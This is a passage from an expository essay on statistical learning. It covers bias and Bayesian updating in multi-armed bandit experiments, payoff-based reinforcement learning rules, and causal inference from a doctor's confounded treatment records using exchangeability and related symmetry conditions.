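$$P(h_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\;\times\int \alpha^{w_A}(1-\alpha)^{l_A}\,\beta^{w_B}(1-\beta)^{l_B}\,dQ(\alpha,\beta).$$

The integral is the probability of the same rewards for someone who fixed the same list of actions in advance, so any effect of order comes from the product in front. In the opening example, the integral is 1/6 for a win and a loss on A in either order, but the product is 1 if the win comes first and 0 if the loss comes first.

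To update on the history, the gambler divides the contribution of each pair of rates by the total. The product appears in both and cancels:

$$dQ(\alpha,\beta\mid h_n)=\frac{\alpha^{w_A}(1-\alpha)^{l_A}\beta^{w_B}(1-\beta)^{l_B}\,dQ(\alpha,\beta)}{\int \alpha^{w_A}(1-\alpha)^{l_A}\beta^{w_B}(1-\beta)^{l_B}\,dQ(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

Suppose two gamblers each have two wins and a loss on A, followed by a loss on B. Given these rewards, the opening gambler was certain to choose the machines in this order, while a gambler who tossed a fair coin before each play had a 1/16 chance of doing so. If both start with a uniform prior for A's rate, independent of B's, both should now give A a 3/5 chance of paying on its next play.

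Slivkins proves in general that the posterior is the same for every algorithm that could have produced the history. Reordering the rounds doesn't change it either. An onlooker with the complete record can therefore learn as much about the machines as the gambler did, without knowing why the gambler switched machines.

This works only if the choices depend on nothing but the history and randomness independent of the machines, as a policy requires. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) models this randomness as a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at each stage, and doesn't let the experimenter's rule depend on the unknown parameters. A gambler who switches machines out of superstition meets the condition, but one who follows a technician's tips may not, because the technician may recommend A more often when $\alpha$ is high. The choice factors then contain $\alpha$ and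 no longer cancel. The same problem affects anyone who learns from a doctor's choices without knowing the doctor's reasons.

The gambler also has to update on the whole history. Slivkins gives an example where conditioning on only part of it makes the posterior depend on the policy. Suppose two gamblers both have independent uniform priors on the win probabilities of A and B, and both will play A in round 2 only if they win in round 1. One starts with A and the other with B. If you learn only that a gambler won on A in round 2, you can infer that they also won in round 1. The gambler who started with A has then won on A twice, so the probability of another win on A is 3/4. The gambler who started with B has won on A only once, so the probability is 2/3.

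### Tables and stacks of rewards

In the table of rewards, a gambler who plays B in round 5 sees the fifth cell of B's column. Many statisticians instead picture a stack of sealed envelopes for each machine, where each play opens that machine's next envelope. The first play of B opens B's first envelope, whether it happens in round 1 or round 50. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) set up their bandit problem this way in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, draw a table but read it as a set of stacks, moving down a column only when the gambler plays that machine.

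The two pictures can give different rewards from the same numbers. Suppose A's column starts with 1, 0 and B's with 0, 1, and the gambler plays B and then A. Reading by rounds, the gambler sees B's first cell and then A's second, so the rewards are 0 and 0. Reading by stacks, the gambler sees B's first cell and then A's first, so the rewards are 0 and 1.

The probabilities are the same either way if all the cells are independent once the machines' reward distributions are known. Whatever the gambler has seen, each unseen cell in A's column then has the same distribution as the others, so it doesn't matter which one comes next. Strongly exchangeable beliefs about an endless table make the cells independent in this way, so a gambler whose belief satisfies Piermont and Teper's conditions can use either picture.

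But the two pictures differ when results in the same row are related. Suppose A and B are fair coins that always match within a row. A gambler who reads the table by rounds sees only one cell in each row, so the rewards look like independent tosses. A gambler who reads it by stacks and plays A and then B sees both cells in the first row, which always match. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the stacks are independent of each other.

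The table suits a machine whose odds change with the date, and the stack suits one that wears out with use. *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) allows some dependence between a machine's successive rewards, but only for "rested" bandits, in which a machine advances to its next reward only when somebody plays it.

The main advantage of the stack is that the contents of the envelopes don't depend on the policy, which only affects how many the gambler opens. *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026) uses this to analyse experiments in which two algorithms share a set of stacks. The third play of machine A then gives the same reward under both algorithms, even if they reach it in different rounds.

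### Why average rewards are biased

Suppose A's payout rate is actually 1/2, and the opening gambler records A's average reward after two rounds. A's first two envelopes determine what the gambler sees:

| A's first two envelopes | Probability | Plays of A | Average reward on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss, then anything | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| A win, then a loss | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two wins | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

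The expected average is 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/8, although the machine pays half the time. The gambler plays A again only after a win, and the second result then tends to bring the average back down towards 1/2. After a loss the gambler leaves, so the average stays at 0.

Shin and colleagues give a formula for the bias. Let $N$ be the number of plays of A, $\hat\mu$ its average reward and $\mu$ its true mean. The total reward from A is $\hat\mu N$. Each play of A adds $\mu$ on average, whatever led the gambler to choose it, so the expected total is $\mu E[N]$. But the expected total also equals $E[\hat\mu]E[N]$ plus the covariance of $\hat\mu$ and $N$. Setting the two equal gives

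$$E[\hat\mu]-\mu=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{E[N]}.$$

In the example, the covariance is 3/16 and the expected number of plays is 3/2, which gives a bias of −1/8. The average is biased downward whenever a machine with better results gets more plays, as it does under most policies designed to earn rewards.

Pooling the plays of many gamblers removes the bias. If 1,000 gamblers follow this policy on machines with a win rate of 1/2, they will play A about 1,500 times and win about 750 of those plays. Dividing total wins by total plays gives about 1/2, the correct rate, but the average of the gamblers' own averages will be about 0.375.

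Other habits push the average up. Suppose someone alternates between the machines and stops as soon as A wins for the first time. If A's rate is 1/2, the expected average for A is about 0.69. Someone who plays every machine equally often and then reports only the best-looking one will also tend to overstate its rate. Shin and colleagues call earlier work by Nie and colleagues misleading for practitioners because it covered only a machine and a stopping time fixed in advance. People often want to know about the machine that did best, and its average can be too high even if the algorithm's way of choosing machines pushes averages down.

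Wang and colleagues calculated the size of the bias for a class of algorithms that includes UCB1. In round $t$, UCB1 plays the machine with the largest value of $\bar x+\sqrt{2\log t/n}$, where $\bar x$ is its average reward and $n$ its number of plays, so machines with few plays get a bonus. For two equally good machines whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the main term of the formula for the bias implies that each average is about 0.13 standard errors too low after 1,000 rounds and still about 0.10 too low after a million. If one machine is strictly better than the rest, the bias in its average is much smaller. Larger bonuses for machines with few plays reduce the bias, but they also reduce the total reward because the algorithm plays bad machines more often.

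A biased average can still converge to the true mean. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions for this under several kinds of adaptive choice. In the simplest case, the gambler keeps returning to A forever and so eventually opens every envelope in A's stack. The average of the first $n$ envelopes then converges to the true mean as $n$ grows.

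### What Bayesians and frequentists conclude

A Bayesian updates on the history that happened. After one loss on A and a switch to B, the opening gambler gives A's next play a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the policy. A frequentist asks how often a method would go wrong if people used it repeatedly on machines with a fixed rate. The policy then matters because it affects how often each history occurs.

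Both sides can use the same measure of evidence. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) assumes that rewards depend only on the chosen arm's distribution, and that choices depend only on the history and the algorithm. Under these assumptions, the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the algorithm. This ratio is the probability of a complete history under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

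The error rate of a test based on this ratio depends on the policy. Suppose the hypotheses are that A's rate is 3/4 and that it is 1/4. After a win and a loss on A, the ratio is 1 under any policy. But if the rate is 1/4, a gambler who always plays A twice has a 7/16 chance of getting a ratio of at least 1, while one who leaves A after a loss has only a 1/4 chance. A frequentist therefore has to know the policy to get a particular error rate, but a Bayesian can update on the rewards without knowing it.

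The Bayesian's estimates are right on average over the prior, but not necessarily on average for each fixed rate. The opening gambler estimates A's rate at 1/3 after a loss, 1/2 after a win and a loss, and 3/4 after two wins. Under the uniform prior, these outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, so the estimates average to 1/2, the prior mean. If A's rate is 1/2, however, the estimates average to about 0.479.

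Du, Nair and Janson (2025) prove in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* that the choice of prior stops mattering with enough data, under fairly mild conditions, as long as the learner keeps playing every machine. A Bayesian's 95 percent interval for a machine's mean reward then matches the one a frequentist would compute by treating the rewards as i.i.d. But that interval can contain the true mean less than 95 percent of the time. This happens when a learner chooses machines in large batches using Thompson's rule, described below, and two machines are exactly equally good, because their average rewards then don't follow a normal distribution even in the long run.

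The Bayesian can accept this without contradiction, because the 95 percent is an average over the prior and a continuous prior gives exact ties a probability of zero. That seems good enough for a gambler who believes the prior, but a drug regulator who wants a guarantee for every possible pair of drugs can reasonably reject it. The prior can also matter for a long time because, as Du and colleagues point out, the number of times an efficient algorithm plays bad machines grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

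### The value of trying an unknown machine

Suppose machine B is known to pay 55 percent of the time, the gambler has a uniform prior for A's payout rate, and two plays are left. Playing B twice gives an expected total reward of 1.10.

A's first play has only a 1/2 chance of winning, so trying it costs 0.05 at first. But after a win, the chance of another rises to 2/3, and the gambler should stay. After a loss it falls to 1/3, and the gambler should switch to B. The expected total is

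$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot0.55\approx1.108.$$

Trying A first is therefore slightly better. If the gambler knew that A's rate was 0.5, playing A once and B once would give an expected total of only 1.05. The first play of A has the same chance of winning in both cases. A is worth trying first because its result can change the second choice, which it can do only when the gambler is uncertain about A's rate.

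Some kinds of uncertainty about A don't justify trying it first. If the gambler thinks A pays either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time, with equal probability, a win on A raises the chance of another to only 5/8. Trying A first is then worth about 1.088, which is less than playing B twice.

If the gambler gives A a 1/2 chance of winning on the first play, trying A and staying only after a win is worth $0.775+P(11)$, where $P(11)$ is the probability that two plays of A both win. This is better than playing B twice if $P(11)$ is above 0.325. Only the uniform prior favors trying A, since it gives 1/3, while the two-rate prior gives 5/16 and certainty that A's rate is 1/2 gives 1/4. The gambler can make this decision from betting prices on A's next two plays, without considering A's payout rate.

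Information is more valuable when there are more plays, because the gambler has longer to benefit from finding a good machine. With two plays, a gambler with a uniform prior for A should try A first if B pays less than 5/9 of the time, or about 0.556. With three plays, this break-even rate rises to 13/22, or about 0.591.

### Thompson's rule and the Gittins index

Computing the best policy this way soon becomes difficult because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. In 1933, William Thompson proposed a simpler rule, now called Thompson sampling. The gambler's chance of playing each machine equals the probability, given the history, that it is the best. Slivkins describes an equivalent procedure in which the gambler draws a possible rate for each machine from the posterior and plays the machine with the highest draw.

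With B's rate known to be 0.55 and a uniform prior for A's, Thompson's rule plays A 45 percent of the time. This rises to about 70 percent after a win on A and falls to about 20 percent after a loss. These probabilities depend only on the history, and the rule's random draws are independent of the machines, so the policy cancels. The gambler can therefore compute the posterior without adjusting for how the rule chose the machines.

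Thompson's rule doesn't depend on how many plays remain. In the two-play problem its expected total is about 1.07, less than that of playing B twice. But over long runs it does much better. Slivkins shows that its expected loss compared with always playing the best machine grows roughly as the square root of the number of plays, so the loss per play goes to zero.

That result assumes that the rates come from the gambler's prior and don't change. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, show that the rule can do poorly when machines change, because it ignores how quickly information about each machine goes out of date. Assuming the wrong family of reward distributions can also matter. Fan and Glynn find that this makes little difference while the machines are so similar that the gambler hasn't yet identified the best one. Over much longer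 runs, algorithms tuned for low losses become very sensitive to small errors in the assumed distribution.

The Gittins index, published by John Gittins in 1979, gives an exactly optimal policy under stricter assumptions. The gambler plays forever and values each reward at a fixed fraction of the value it would have had one play earlier. The machines' rates are independent under the prior, and the gambler learns about a machine only by playing it.

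A machine's index is a break-even rate, like the 5/9 in the two-play problem. Suppose the gambler can play the machine for as long as they like, then switch permanently to another machine with a known rate. The index is the known rate at which the gambler is indifferent between switching at once and playing the uncertain machine at least once more. Gittins showed that the best policy is always to play the machine with the highest index. This reduces a problem with many machines to a separate problem for each machine.

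If each reward is worth 90 percent of the one before, a machine with a uniform prior has an index of about 0.70. The gambler should therefore try it over a machine known to pay 69 percent of the time. The rule of always choosing the machine with the highest index isn't valid in general when the rates are related, because a play of A then changes what the gambler knows about B. It also may not be optimal when the number of plays is fixed.

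### Learning from payoffs alone

Both rules require a prior over payout rates. Many animals, and probably most gamblers, have no such prior and may just keep track of which choices have been rewarded. Huttegger (2017), in *Bounded Rationality*, studies such "payoff-based" learners, who ignore information about the state of the world. He argues that symmetry principles can justify some of their rules, much as exchangeability and Johnson's postulate justify Carnap's.

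**Average reinforcement learning.** The simplest such learner keeps an average payoff for each machine and prefers the machine with the highest average. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* connects this rule with partial exchangeability. Suppose the learner's beliefs about the machines' payoffs are partially exchangeable, and Johnson's postulate holds for each machine separately. If payoff $u_j$ has come up $n_j$ times in $n$ plays of a machine, Johnson's formula gives it a probability of $(n_j+a_j)/(n+a)$ on the next play, where $a$ is the sum of the constants. The expected payoff of the next play is then

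$$\frac{\sum_j n_j u_j+\sum_j a_j u_j}{n+a}.$$

This is the machine's average payoff, with a few imaginary plays added. For example, suppose a machine has paid 0 five times, 1 four times and 5 once, for a total of 9. If all three constants are 1, the three imaginary plays add 6 to the total, and the expected payoff is 15/13, or about 1.15. The learner can store only a running total and the number of plays for each machine, and still have the same expectations as a Bayesian with a Dirichlet prior.

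Learners with the same expectations can still choose differently. A learner who always plays the machine with the highest expected payoff would never try A in the two-play problem, because 0.50 is less than 0.55, and would still never try it with a million plays ahead. Choosing at random now and then solves this problem. If the learner keeps returning to every machine, the averages converge to the true means, even though they are biased before then.

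In what Huttegger calls the **basic model of reinforcement learning**, the learner keeps a positive number for each machine, called its propensity, instead of estimating payoffs. It chooses machines with probabilities proportional to their propensities, and adds each payoff to the propensity of the machine that gave it. If two machines, A and B, both start with propensity 1 and A pays 1, the chance of playing A next rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

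If both machines always pay 1, the propensities behave like tickets in a Pólya urn. The learner's choices are then exchangeable, and the long-run share of plays on A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner may end up playing A almost all the time, even though A is no better than B.

Huttegger derives the model from two principles. The first is a choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced in the late 1950s, as part of a theory that replaces preferences with choice probabilities. It requires the relative probability of choosing A over B to stay the same whatever other machines are available. If every choice has positive probability, each machine must then have a weight $q$ such that

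$$P(\text{choose } a \text{ from } S)=\frac{q_a}{\sum_{b\in S}q_b}$$

for every set $S$ of available machines. In the basic model the weights are the propensities.

The economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 objection to Luce's axiom also applies to slot machines. Suppose a gambler is equally likely to choose A or B, and the casino then installs an exact copy of B. If the gambler sees no difference between B and its copy, they might well still choose A half the time. But if they are equally likely to choose B or the copy, the axiom requires the probability of choosing A to fall to 1/3. The axiom therefore seems reasonable for machines that the learner regards as distinct, but not as a general requirement of rationality.

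**Commutative learning.** The second principle concerns how propensities change. A learning operator $L$ takes a propensity $x$ and a payoff $u$ and gives the new propensity $L(x,u)$. The operator is commutative if receiving the same two payoffs in either order has the same effect:

$$L(L(x,u),v)=L(L(x,v),u).$$

Commutativity is much like exchangeability, but it applies to the learner's dispositions instead of to probabilities for rewards. Adding each payoff $u$ to the propensity is commutative, and so is multiplying the propensity by $1+u$. A rule that keeps 90 percent of the old propensity and adds 10 percent of the latest payoff isn't commutative. Starting from 0, a win (payoff 1) and then a loss (payoff 0) gives 0.09, and the reverse order gives 0.10. That rule gives recent payoffs more weight, which makes sense if the machines may be changing.

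*Marley's Axioms* (2017), an appendix to Huttegger's book, applies the mathematical psychologist A. A. J. Marley's work on such operators to reinforcement learning. Under some further conditions, a commutative rule is additive on a suitable scale of propensities, meaning that each payoff adds an amount that doesn't depend on the current propensity. For example, the rule that multiplies by $1+u$ becomes additive on a logarithmic scale. The basic model is the case where the amount added is the payoff itself, with no change of scale.

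**Rationality without a full prior.** Huttegger argues that these rules are rational on grounds of consistency and symmetry. A learner judges that some things are irrelevant, such as the order of payoffs, and uses a learning rule consistent with that judgement. In his view, payoff-based learners and Bayesians follow the same core principles but use different information. He places this view within Richard Jeffrey's "radical probabilism", which accepts ways of learning other than conditioning on observed facts.

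The argument is more convincing for average reinforcement learning than for the basic model. A learner who keeps averages has the same expectations as a Bayesian with a particular prior, even if the learner never thinks of one. The basic model's propensities determine only how likely the learner is to choose each machine, and they needn't match any belief about what the machines will pay. Huttegger accepts that such models often can't be reconciled with maximising expected utility.

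Consistency is arguably a weak requirement if a consistent learner may ignore a better machine. But Bayesian consistency doesn't guarantee good results either. A Bayesian who is certain that A never pays will ignore it for as long as B pays anything, however good A is. Payoff-based rules can at least fit a learner's beliefs and limited memory. They can also conflict with those beliefs, as when a learner who thinks that A pays on every second play uses a commutative rule.

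## A doctor's records: learning from choices someone else made

A doctor has given each of 1,000 patients one of two drugs, and a researcher has to use the doctor's records to choose a drug for the next patient. The records list which drug each patient received and whether the patient recovered. They don't include how ill each patient was, which the doctor knew and took into account when choosing the drug.

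Half of the patients were mild cases. The new drug cures 80 percent of mild cases and 40 percent of severe ones, while the old drug cures 90 percent and 50 percent. The old drug is better for everyone, but the doctor gave the new one to 90 percent of the mild cases and only 10 percent of the severe ones:

| | On the new drug | Recovered | On the old drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 450 | 360 | 50 | 45 |
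| Severe | 50 | 20 | 450 | 225 |
| All | 500 | 380 (76%) | 500 | 270 (54%) |

The researcher sees only the bottom row, where the worse drug looks better by 22 percentage points. This is called confounding. A hidden factor, the severity of the illness, influenced both which drug each patient took and whether they recovered.

### The right parameter for a different question

The researcher has no reason to care about the order of the records, so the pairs of drug and outcome are exchangeable. If the file could go on forever, de Finetti's theorem would give these pairs a latent parameter made up of four proportions: 0.38 of patients take the new drug and recover, 0.12 take it and don't, 0.27 take the old drug and recover, and 0.23 take it and don't.

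These are the right numbers for predicting the next entry in the doctor's file. If the doctor gives the next patient the new drug, that patient has a 76 percent chance of recovering, because the doctor's choice is evidence of a mild case. But if the researcher picks the drug without knowing the severity, the choice gives no evidence about it. The chance of recovery with the new drug is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60 percent, compared with 70 percent for the old one.

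Write $r(a,s)$ for the recovery rate with drug $a$ at severity $s$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the doctor's probability of choosing $a$ at that severity. The two predictions are

$$\frac{\sum_s P(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,r(a,s)}{\sum_s P(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_s P(s)\,r(a,s).$$

A gambler's policy cancels because it depends only on the history. The doctor's policy depends on the severity, so it stays inside the sums and changes the weights.

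More records wouldn't help. Suppose that severity makes no difference, that the new drug cures 76 percent of all patients and the old one 54 percent, and that the doctor chooses by tossing a coin. The new drug would then be the right choice, but the records would have exactly the same distribution as before, so the researcher couldn't use them to determine which situation is the real one.

### Which patients the next one resembles

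Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, argued that inference goes from people already observed to one new person, and that a judgement of exchangeability should connect them. Their main example is Simpson's paradox, in which splitting the data into groups reverses a comparison. Overall, 50 percent of 40 treated patients recovered, compared with 40 percent of 40 untreated patients. But among men, 60 percent of the treated and 70 percent of the untreated recovered, and among women, 20 percent of the treated and 30 percent of the untreated did. Women recovered less often than men, and three quarters of the treated patients were men, perhaps because the doctor distrusted the treatment and was reluctant to give it to women.

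For a new patient of unknown sex, the statistician needs the probability that the patient is male if treated. In the records, 75 percent of treated patients are male, but that share results from how the doctor chose whom to treat. Lindley and Novick think the statistician may well judge that the new decision to treat does not depend on the patient's sex. The probability that the patient is male is then 50 percent, as in the population, and the chance of recovery is 40 percent with the treatment and 50 percent without it.

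They then apply the same numbers to a different example. The treatment becomes a white variety of a plant and the control a black one. Recovery becomes a high yield, and being male becomes growing tall. White plants have high yields 50 percent of the time and black plants 40 percent, although black plants do better both among tall plants and among short ones. Here the farmer should plant the white variety. A plant's height depends partly on its variety, so the next white plant will tend to grow tall, as earlier ones did. The farmer can judge the next plant exchangeable with earlier plants of the same variety in both height and yield, and so can use the overall rates.

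So no rule for analysing such a table can be right in both cases. Lindley and Novick avoided explaining the difference in terms of causes because they thought the concept too hard to define. Their judgements of exchangeability give the right answers, but seem to require causal knowledge, namely that sex precedes the treatment and that variety affects height. Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020), in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, recount that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal models, disputed the approach on similar grounds. He argued that probability theory alone is not adequate for causal reasoning.

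**Choosing a drug and taking it.** Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, locates the problem by separating the drug that the doctor selects from the drug that the patient takes. They are normally the same, but somebody could step in between and switch them. In the example, a patient's chance of recovery depends on both:

| | Takes the new drug | Takes the old drug |
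|---|---|---|
| Doctor selected the new drug | 76% | 86% |
| Doctor selected the old drug | 44% | 54% |
| Any patient | 60% | 70% |

The researcher needs the bottom row, but every patient in the records took the drug the doctor chose, so the records give the 76 and the 54 instead.

Dawid calls the doctor's selection ignorable if, once we know which drug a patient takes, the drug selected makes no difference to the chance of recovery. The first two rows of the table would then be equal, and the records would give the right numbers. Nobody can test this with the records, because every patient in them took the drug the doctor selected. Dawid thinks the most convincing ground for assuming ignorability is knowing that a randomising device made the selection. Lindley and Novick add that randomisation is useful but not strictly necessary. A careful allocation by hand is enough if the person judging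 it thinks that nothing relevant influenced it, but other people will more readily trust a coin toss.

Dawid also distinguishes two judgements of exchangeability. Pre-treatment exchangeability means that if every patient, including the next one, were to take the same drug, reordering the patients would not change any probability. Post-treatment exchangeability means that the next patient, after taking a drug, is exchangeable with the patients who took it in the records. In the example, the researcher can accept pre-treatment exchangeability but must reject post-treatment exchangeability, because 90 percent of the patients on the new drug were mild cases. Ignorability allows the researcher to go from the first judgement to the second.

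**Swapping two patients' drugs.** Saarela and colleagues express the same requirement as a symmetry. If the groups are comparable, swapping the drugs of a patient who got the new one and a patient who got the old one shouldn't change the joint probability of a result for each drug. In the example, the swap lowers the chance of recovery on the new drug from 76 percent to 44 percent and raises it on the old drug from 54 percent to 86 percent.

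The symmetry returns if the two patients are equally ill. Among mild cases, the new drug cures 80 percent and the old one 90 percent, whichever patient takes which. A researcher who knew the severities could therefore compare the drugs within each level and average the differences, weighted by how common each level is:

$$0.5\times(0.8-0.9)+0.5\times(0.4-0.5)=-0.1.$$

Statisticians call this standardisation. In a real study, the researcher has to decide which factors to include. Saarela and colleagues give the example of HIV patients, who are more likely to start antiretroviral therapy when their count of CD4 immune cells is low. Comparing patients with equal counts makes the treated and untreated groups more alike, but it removes the confounding only if the count reflects enough of what led to the treatment decision.

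### Two meanings of "exchangeability"

De Finetti's exchangeability is a symmetry in someone's probabilities for observations. In causal research, especially epidemiology, "exchangeability" usually means there is no confounding, so a patient's treatment carries no information about how that patient would have done under either treatment. "Conditional exchangeability" means this holds among patients who share certain known characteristics, such as CD4 count.

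The doctor's records are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense but not in the epidemiologists' sense. The reverse can also happen. If a doctor picks between two drugs by tossing a coin while nursing care steadily improves, the patients given one drug stay comparable to those given the other, but the order of the records matters because later patients recover more often.

Saarela and colleagues trace the connection between the two meanings to a suggestion by Lindley and Novick, which the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins took up in 1986. Later authors defined the term through potential outcomes, the results a patient would have under each treatment. Saarela and colleagues think the link to de Finetti was then lost. They want to restore it and argue that de Finetti's idea is enough for causal inference without potential outcomes or other special devices.

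That seems too strong. Their symmetry compares what happened with what would have happened after a swap, and they write it using a function that gives each patient's result under either treatment. They acknowledge that this is essentially the same as potential outcomes. De Finetti's condition does not require potential outcomes, because it concerns only results that people could observe and bet on.

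### Treating records and actions alike

In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) ask whether a symmetry in the data alone could do for decisions what exchangeability does for prediction. They start from a decision model, which assigns each option a probability distribution over everything that might follow. The options themselves have no probabilities, because the decision maker is free to choose among them.

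The model contains a sequence of inputs $D_1, D_2, \dots$ and outputs $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$, such as drugs and recoveries. Some pairs come from the records and others from the decision maker's own later actions. Johnston and colleagues say that the pairs have conditionally independent and identical responses if there is an unknown response function $H$ such that

$$P_\alpha(Y_1=y_1,\dots,Y_n=y_n\mid D_1=d_1,\dots,D_n=d_n,\,H)=\prod_{i=1}^n H(y_i\mid d_i)$$

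for every option $\alpha$. The function gives the probability of each output for each input, and it is the same for the records and for the decision maker's own cases. If this held for drugs and recoveries, the researcher could simply read the recovery rates off the records.

Their representation theorem shows that this is equivalent to a symmetry called input–output contractibility, which has two parts. Exchange commutativity means that reordering inputs together with their outputs doesn't change the probability of the outputs given the inputs. Locality means that an output doesn't depend on other cases' inputs. Both must hold after conditioning on some further variable $W$.

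Locality is a separate requirement because a treatment's effect can depend on how many people get it, even when reordering the people makes no difference. Giving one person 100 dollars makes that person 100 dollars richer, but giving it to everyone causes inflation, so each person's real gain depends on what all the others received.

The variable $W$ is included because someone else's choice can be informative. Suppose one of two arms always pays 100 dollars and the other never pays. An observer watches two people choose but doesn't see the payouts. The first person knows which arm pays, and the second is guessing. If they choose different arms, the observer is certain that the first wins and the second loses. Swapping the two cases therefore changes the probabilities, although each arm would pay the same to anyone. The swap makes no difference to an observer who already knows which arm pays,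 so $W$ can be the identity of the paying arm.

Johnston and colleagues' theorem resembles Piermont and Teper's, except that Piermont and Teper's gambler fixes the actions in advance, so the actions can't reveal anything. Johnston and colleagues require that each input occurs infinitely often and that, given the response function, outputs are independent of later inputs. They leave open how to generalise the theorem to cases where people choose inputs in response to earlier results, as gamblers do.

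De Finetti's theorem was useful because people often find exchangeability easy to accept. Johnston and colleagues call their result negative because input–output contractibility is usually unreasonable to assume. This assumption implies that a large enough set of records is as good a guide to the decision maker's next case as the results of the decision maker's own actions.

They give the example of a novelist who has written 1,000 books, has unlimited data on other people's books, and wants to know whether a romance or a science fiction novel would sell better. If all the books share one response function, the sales of 999 of the novelist's own books add nothing to the prediction for the remaining one. Similarly, a researcher who had assigned treatments to 1,000 patients by coin toss and seen recovery rates of 60 and 70 percent would have to ignore those results and keep believing the doctor's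 rates of 76 and 54 percent.

Hardly anyone would accept this. The assumption can be reasonable for systems built to behave regularly, such as a light switch, or when the inputs include the hidden factors. In the example, the doctor's and the researcher's patients share a response function if the input is the drug together with the severity. Johnston, in *Statistical Causal Modelling and Decision Theory*, points out that standard causal models avoid the criticism in this way, because their input–output pairs aren't fully observable. But then the researcher can't read the response function off the records.

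### Actions that have precedent

Johnston and colleagues propose an alternative assumption, which they call precedent. Informally, the assumption is that people have already done whatever the decision maker can do, in the same circumstances, and that the data include the results. The decision maker doesn't need to know which records match the present case.

Suppose the output depends on an observed input $X$ and a hidden one $E$ through a shared response function. Precedent requires that every combination of $X$ and $E$ that could arise from the decision maker's action has positive probability in the records. This condition holds in the drug example because the doctor gave both drugs to some mild and some severe cases. It would fail if no severe case had ever received the new drug.

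Precedent alone isn't enough for choosing a drug, because it holds in the example and the records are still misleading. Johnston and colleagues therefore look for evidence in the data that the hidden factor doesn't matter. They describe people who went to dieticians, sports coaches, general practitioners or surgeons to manage their weight. These groups probably used different methods and had different reasons for seeking help. If mortality at a given body mass index is nevertheless the same in every group, the method seems to make no difference to mortality beyond its effect on weight.

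The drug version needs records from several hospitals. Suppose half the cases at a second hospital are also mild, but its doctors give the new drug to 60 percent of mild cases and 40 percent of severe ones. Its recovery rates are 64 percent with the new drug and 66 percent with the old one. The first hospital's rates were 76 and 54 percent, so the researcher can tell that something besides the drug matters. If hospitals with different prescribing habits all had the same recovery rates for each drug, the researcher could take this as evidence that severity was unimportant.

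A coincidence can make this inference wrong. Suppose only 30 percent of a third hospital's patients are mild cases, and its doctors give the new drug to 75 percent of the mild cases and one in 28 of the severe ones. Mild cases then make up 90 percent of its patients on the new drug and 10 percent of those on the old one, just as in the first hospital. Both hospitals therefore report 76 and 54, even though severity matters a great deal.

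An assumption called absolute continuity of conditionals rules out such coincidences. Given how recovery depends on drug, severity and hospital, and how common severe cases are in each hospital, the researcher is uncertain only about how often each hospital gives each drug at each severity. The assumption is that this uncertainty is spread smoothly enough that any exact balance between those rates has probability zero, even after the researcher has seen that the hospitals agree.

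Johnston and colleagues use precedent and this assumption to prove that the observed inputs and outputs share a response function if the output is independent of the group given the observed input. This function also applies to the decision maker's own actions. To prove this, they express the independence as a polynomial equation in the prescribing rates. If the hidden factor affected the output, the equation would hold only on a set of rates with probability zero. The hidden factor therefore has no effect once the observed input is known, and the researcher can use the recorded rates.

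The assumption is hard to judge directly. Johnston and colleagues defend it with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the mechanisms in a system, such as how doctors prescribe and how patients respond, aren't finely adjusted to each other. They must also assume that the group and the hidden factor both influence the input.

That last assumption can easily fail. Suppose half the cases at every hospital are mild and half are severe, and each hospital chooses between two drugs by tossing a coin whose bias differs from hospital to hospital. Every hospital reports a recovery rate of 60 percent for one drug and 70 percent for the other, so recovery is independent of the hospital given the drug. But if the researcher's own clinic treats only severe cases, the rates there are 40 and 50 percent. Precedent holds, since the hospitals have treated severe cases with both drugs,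 but severity didn't influence the choice of drug, so the theorem doesn't apply. A researcher who can't observe severity would have difficulty noticing this.

Exact independence is also impossible to observe in finite data, and Johnston and colleagues don't know how much of the theorem still holds when independence is only approximate. They suggest testing the idea where both reliable experiments and observational data exist. Until someone does that, the theorem seems most useful for explaining why agreement between varied sources is reassuring.

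### Causal de Finetti theorems

Differences between groups can also help to show which of two variables is the cause. Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, study an infinite exchangeable sequence of pairs $(X_i,Y_i)$ in which each variable is 0 or 1. De Finetti's original theorem gives such pairs a latent parameter. It can be split into $\theta$, which determines how common $X=1$ is, and $\psi$, which determines how $Y$ depends on $X$. But the theorem allows $\theta$ and $\psi$ to be related, so that learning one gives information about the other.

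Guo and colleagues add a condition: once the first $n$ values of $X$ are known, the next value of $X$ carries no information about the first $n$ values of $Y$. The two parameters can then be independent, with separate mixing measures $\mu$ and $\nu$:

$$P(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n)=\iint\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,\psi)\,p(x_i\mid\theta)\,d\mu(\theta)\,d\nu(\psi).$$

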